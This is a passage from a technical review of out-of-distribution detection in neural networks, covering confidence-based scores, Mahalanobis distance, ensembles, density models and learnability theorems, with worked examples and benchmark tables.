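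As an example of confident mistakes, they used the "striped" class of the Textures dataset. Logit-based scores did about as well as chance on it, and a ResNet-50 was highly confident on many of its images. The class is a poor example, though, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had already found a zebra in it. ImageNet has a zebra class, so the classifier may be right about some of these images.

For broader evidence, they tested 14 networks, including several pretrained on very large datasets, on three OOD sets. The table gives the FPR@95 of MSP for four of the networks.

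| Network | ImageNet-OOD (%) | Textures (%) | iNaturalist (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 70.3 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 55.1 | 62.7 |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2 | 48.0 | 44.8 |

Across all 14 networks and three sets, MSP accepted 66.5% of the OOD images. The largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the predictions all accepted more than 60%. Confident answers to unfamiliar images are therefore common, but these figures don't show whether overlapping features or the choice of score causes them.

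Li and colleagues found similar failures in text. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, the FPR@95 of MSP was 95.6%, about what a random score would get. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so this is covariate shift, and by the usual convention a detector should accept those pairs. Their other text set, QNLI, is built from questions about Wikipedia articles and has different labels. MSP accepted 82.6% of it.

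The strongest objection to this part of the argument is that label doubt and novelty often occur together. An unfamiliar object usually lacks some features of each known class, so no class gets a high probability. MSP reached an AUROC of about 88% on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it remains competitive with more sophisticated scores. Some operators also want to withhold doubtful answers about familiar images. MSP flags these well, so for those operators, rejecting a cluttered desk may not be an error.

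Uncertainty about which known label fits is a useful but imperfect sign that an input belongs to a new class. It misses some new classes systematically, because an animal with dog-like features raises the dog logit even if its class is new. Li and colleagues added normalised MSP and distance scores to test whether distance could catch what MSP misses. The sum helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The 2026 CORE score, also a sum, beat both of its parts on average, so combining scores can help, but not when an input's penultimate-layer features match those of a known class.

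### The useful directions depend on the outliers

A network may learn a feature that separates a new class from the known ones, but the detector may still fail to use it. To measure this, Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis distance information about the OOD data that a real detector would not have. They found the principal components of the combined ID and OOD features, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC, and computed the distance using only those components.

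For example, suppose the plain distance reaches an AUROC of 70%, the distance with selected directions 82%, and the oracle probe 92%. Of the 30 points of error left by the plain distance, 12 would be attributed to irrelevant features and 8 to indistinguishable ones, leaving 10 unexplained. In the real networks, selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the ViTs it closed nearly all of the gap to the probe.

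The selected directions did not transfer, however. With a ViT-S, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but significantly worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist. In the earlier example with 512 Gaussian features, keeping only nine directions, including the shifted one, raised the AUROC from about 70% to about 99%. The smaller detector would get only 50% on a class shifted in a direction outside those nine. Someone who doesn't know which class will arrive must either keep all the directions and accept about 70%, or keep a few and risk 50%.

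The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM choose directions using only in-distribution data. On ImageNet-OOD, they outperformed the plain Mahalanobis distance for ResNets, but for ViTs they performed about the same or worse.

Balachandran responded to this argument in 2026 and largely agreed with it. After correcting the benchmark leak described earlier, he tested 19 clean combinations of network and data and found the OOD signal "decodable but not detectable". A linear probe with labels reached AUROCs from 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted on ID data alone matched it. The table shows four of the document tests. In each, he removed one class before training.

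| Deleted class | Mahalanobis (%) | Nearest neighbours (%) | Probe with labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memo | 93.7 | 92.4 | 98.5 |
| Résumé | 88.0 | 88.3 | 99.2 |
| Form | 91.4 | 90.2 | 96.7 |
| Scientific | 86.2 | 84.9 | 95.9 |

The probe here used 77 numbers that describe how the network reacts when parts of it are switched off, while the two distances used the ordinary features, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The gap of 5 to 11 points is still in line with what Li and colleagues found. But the distances also detect most of the deleted classes fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole approach is misspecified. Balachandran also distinguishes his leak, which he regards as a fault in the benchmark that a better protocol removes, from the gap between probe and detector, which remains on clean data.

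If the difficulty is not knowing which directions matter, two kinds of outside information could help identify them. One is broad pretraining, which Li and colleagues concede generally helps. Across 54 networks, they found that MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75% accuracy, after which the pretraining data mattered more. ViT and ConvNeXt networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC but barely different accuracy. However, ImageNet-OOD's "new" classes also come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks may have seen them in pretraining, as with the ViTs of Fort and colleagues. Li and colleagues say that such exposure reduces the misspecification.

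The other kind of information is what the operator expects to encounter. A bank worried about forged forms can choose training outliers or feature directions that help detect them. The experiments by Li and colleagues with an extra "unseen" class suggest that this works for inputs close to the chosen examples and fails for others. They consider it unrealistic to obtain representative examples in a field such as autonomous driving, where each surprise differs from the last. That objection is weaker in a factory or hospital where the likely surprises are few and known.

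### Measuring doubt about the model

Some researchers hope to avoid the confusion between label doubt and novelty by measuring epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt about which model is correct given limited data. Its counterpart, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the data themselves, as when a photograph really does show two objects. A common way to estimate the epistemic part is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting points. The calculation uses entropy, which is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one class and largest when it spreads it evenly:

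total uncertainty = average entropy of the networks' predictions + epistemic uncertainty

The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Two invented images and a pair of two-class networks illustrate the split.

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat beside a dog | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Something unfamiliar | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

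The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each class in both cases, so MSP can't separate them, but the epistemic part of the uncertainty does. In principle, this approach can handle multi-label images. It won't help with the dogs in the three-class experiment if every network in the ensemble confidently predicts "cat".

Li and colleagues raise a different objection, that epistemic uncertainty can't be the same thing as being OOD. As the ID training data grow without limit, only one set of parameters remains plausible and epistemic uncertainty disappears, but OOD inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they fitted a Bayesian last layer on ResNet-18 features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, the range of plausible weights shrank and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary classifier.

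The limit argument assumes that ID data eventually determine every parameter, which need not be true of a large network. Suppose a feature is always exactly zero for ID images. No amount of ID data can then determine the weight attached to it, so a Bayesian model would stay uncertain about that weight, and an image that activates the feature would still produce disagreement. More generally, unlimited ID data determine what a model should answer on ID inputs but not elsewhere. Real features are rarely exactly zero, so this effect may be small in practice. Even so, the possibility makes the last-layer experiment, in which more data determine most weights, weak evidence about ensembles of whole networks.

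### Why a better density model can detect worse

The best possible ranking of inputs depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID). A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, which is only the denominator.

Li and colleagues show the difference with inputs that are single numbers. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). The true ID density is highest at 0 and falls equally on both sides, so it ranks inputs by how close they are to 0. Let X be a random ID input and Y a random OOD input. The density ranks them correctly when |X| < |Y|, which is the same as

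(Y − X)(Y + X) > 0

Both factors are normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability 0.921. The factors are independent, and their product is positive when they have the same sign, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079², or 85.5%.

The ratio of the two densities is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x. The best ranking therefore treats smaller numbers as more familiar, however far below 0 they lie. It orders a pair correctly whenever X < Y, so its AUROC is 92.1%. The perfect model of the ID data has an AUROC almost 7 points lower.

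The next table extends the example to models of the form N(μ, 1) and adds a second possible source of OOD inputs, N(−2, 1). The misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ID distribution, and it equals zero for a perfect model.

| Model of the ID data | Misfit | AUROC against N(2, 1) (%) | AUROC against N(−2, 1) (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| μ = 0 (the truth) | 0 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| μ = −1 | 0.5 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
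| μ = 1 | 0.5 | 50.0 | 91.9 |
| μ → −∞ | infinite | 92.1 | 7.9 |

Li and colleagues use only the N(2, 1) case, where worse models of the data can be better detectors. The last column shows how much worse those models do when the new inputs fall on the other side of 0. If both sides are equally likely, the best ranking is by closeness to 0, which is the ranking the true density gives. Their example shows that density isn't always optimal, but it doesn't show that an operator who doesn't know where new inputs will fall should prefer another score.

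Density has another weakness, whatever the OOD inputs are: it depends on the scale used to record the inputs. If ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. If the same inputs are recorded as their squares, density is highest near 0, so small values look the most familiar. Changing the scale on which a camera stores brightness could likewise change which images have the highest density, without changing their content. The ratio of the two densities stays the same because both change by the same factor.

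The experiments on real images agree with the single-number example. Li and colleagues started from the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance, fitted to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, and moved its covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. The model fitted ID images worse at each step, yet the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. Balachandran's explanation is that if the useful signal lies in directions where ID features vary a lot, dividing by the variance shrinks it, while hundreds of nearly constant directions gain weight. But Lee and colleagues had found that scaling by the covariance helped on CIFAR-10, so the signal evidently doesn't always lie in high-variance directions.

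Larger generative models were no more dependable. Among normalizing flows (networks that compute an exact density) trained on photographs of faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images improved with the fit up to a point, then declined. A diffusion transformer (a network that learns to remove noise from images) trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy texture pictures accurately, although it had never trained on any.

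Part of the difficulty is that someone has to choose what to model. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs are split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. A model of breed frequencies gives each dog breed one-hundredth the probability of each cat breed, so dogs look more unfamiliar than cats. A model of only "dog" and "cat" would work better for detecting other species.

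Some researchers replace density with a test for typicality, meaning whether an input lies where most of the probability is. For a Gaussian with 10,000 independent dimensions of variance 1, nearly all samples have a length of about 100, so the origin, with length 0, is highly atypical even though it has the highest density. If the detector checks the average coordinate instead of the length, the origin looks typical, while the point whose coordinates are all 1 looks very odd even though its length is exactly 100. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality also depends on a subjective choice of which property to check.

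### What the learnability theorems rule out

The two-sided example is a small case of a general impossibility result. The theory dates from *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, 2022). Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results from error rates to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They consider a set of possible worlds, each pairing an ID distribution with an OOD distribution. They call OOD detection learnable over that set if a single algorithm, given only ID data, approaches the best achievable result in every world as the amount of data grows.

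Their necessary condition for AUROC applies to worlds that share the same ID data. When two OOD distributions are mixed, the best AUROC against the mixture must equal the average of the best AUROCs against each distribution alone, weighted by their shares of the mixture. In the example, the best rankings against N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1) each reach 92.1%, but the best single ranking against an even mixture reaches only 85.5%, so the condition fails. No algorithm can be close to optimal in both worlds, because the training data are identical and the algorithm has to produce the same kind of ranking in both.

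Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over all possible worlds unless the family of allowed rules is trivial. One cause is overlap between ID and OOD inputs, since no rule can separate two identical inputs. They prove that detection is also not learnable over all worlds without overlap if the family of rules has limited flexibility, as it does for a neural network of fixed size. When such networks are combined with MSP, temperature scaling or the energy score, detection over all non-overlapping worlds is learnable for some network size if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

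Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice. There are about 10^7,398 possible CIFAR-sized images, and the theorem guarantees success only with a large enough network and unlimited data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, objected that OOD detection works better in practice than these results suggest. They distinguished uniform from non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires a number of training samples, fixed in advance, that suffices in every world. Non-uniform learnability lets that number depend on the world, as long as the algorithm eventually stops with a good rule. They allowed any rule, so their findings do not depend on a network's limited flexibility. The table summarises their results.

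| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | No | No |
| The regions are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded width |
| No overlap, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded width |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
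| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID density | Yes | No, even with a bounded width |

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result in the top row is more negative than the earlier one because it rules out even the weaker standard and disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. The other rows show that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, known classes alone can be enough to teach a classifier to spot new ones.

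The algorithm behind several of the positive results accepts an input only if it could not be OOD in any scenario consistent with the training data. When the in-distribution and OOD regions are more than τ apart, every point within τ of a training example must be in-distribution. If the training data are 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 and τ is 0.4, the rule accepts everything from 0.6 to 1.9 and from 2.6 to 3.4. It rejects 2.2 until there is a training example within 0.4 of it. This is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed threshold, and Fang and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour detection becomes accurate with enough data in the far-OOD case, under some further conditions.

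The assumptions in the table fit far-OOD inputs much better than near-OOD ones. Fang and colleagues consider a theory of near-OOD detection an open question, since ID and OOD data may overlap in some near-OOD tasks. Even far-OOD detection can require an enormous amount of data. Dividing a ten-dimensional cube into cells a tenth as wide gives ten billion cells, and a rule of this kind needs examples near all the parts of the ID region that matter. A network that compresses images into fewer useful dimensions makes the task feasible, but it can also create overlap where there was none. For example, the three-class ResNet-18 gave photographs of dogs and cats nearly the same features, although the photographs themselves are never identical.

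The theorems support Li and colleagues' view that training data from known classes alone can't guarantee detection of every new class. But the impossibility applies to any algorithm that learns only from ID data, whether it trains a classifier, an ensemble or a density model. This counts against their claim that OOD detection is not "fundamentally difficult" and that current methods merely ask the wrong question. The claim is right if a dog is the only new input that matters, but when the range of new inputs is unspecified, asking the right question does not supply the information missing from the training data.

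For covariate shift, they would often prefer a classifier that copes with noisy scans or unfamiliar handwriting to one that rejects them, and they point out that network designers deliberately keep predictions stable under such changes. For new classes, they call for methods that at least aim to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. These methods face the same difficulty, because any such estimate needs p(x | OOD), so their designers have to supply outlier examples or state an assumption, such as a minimum distance between known and new inputs. Fang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion mathematically, that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere and different settings need different ones.
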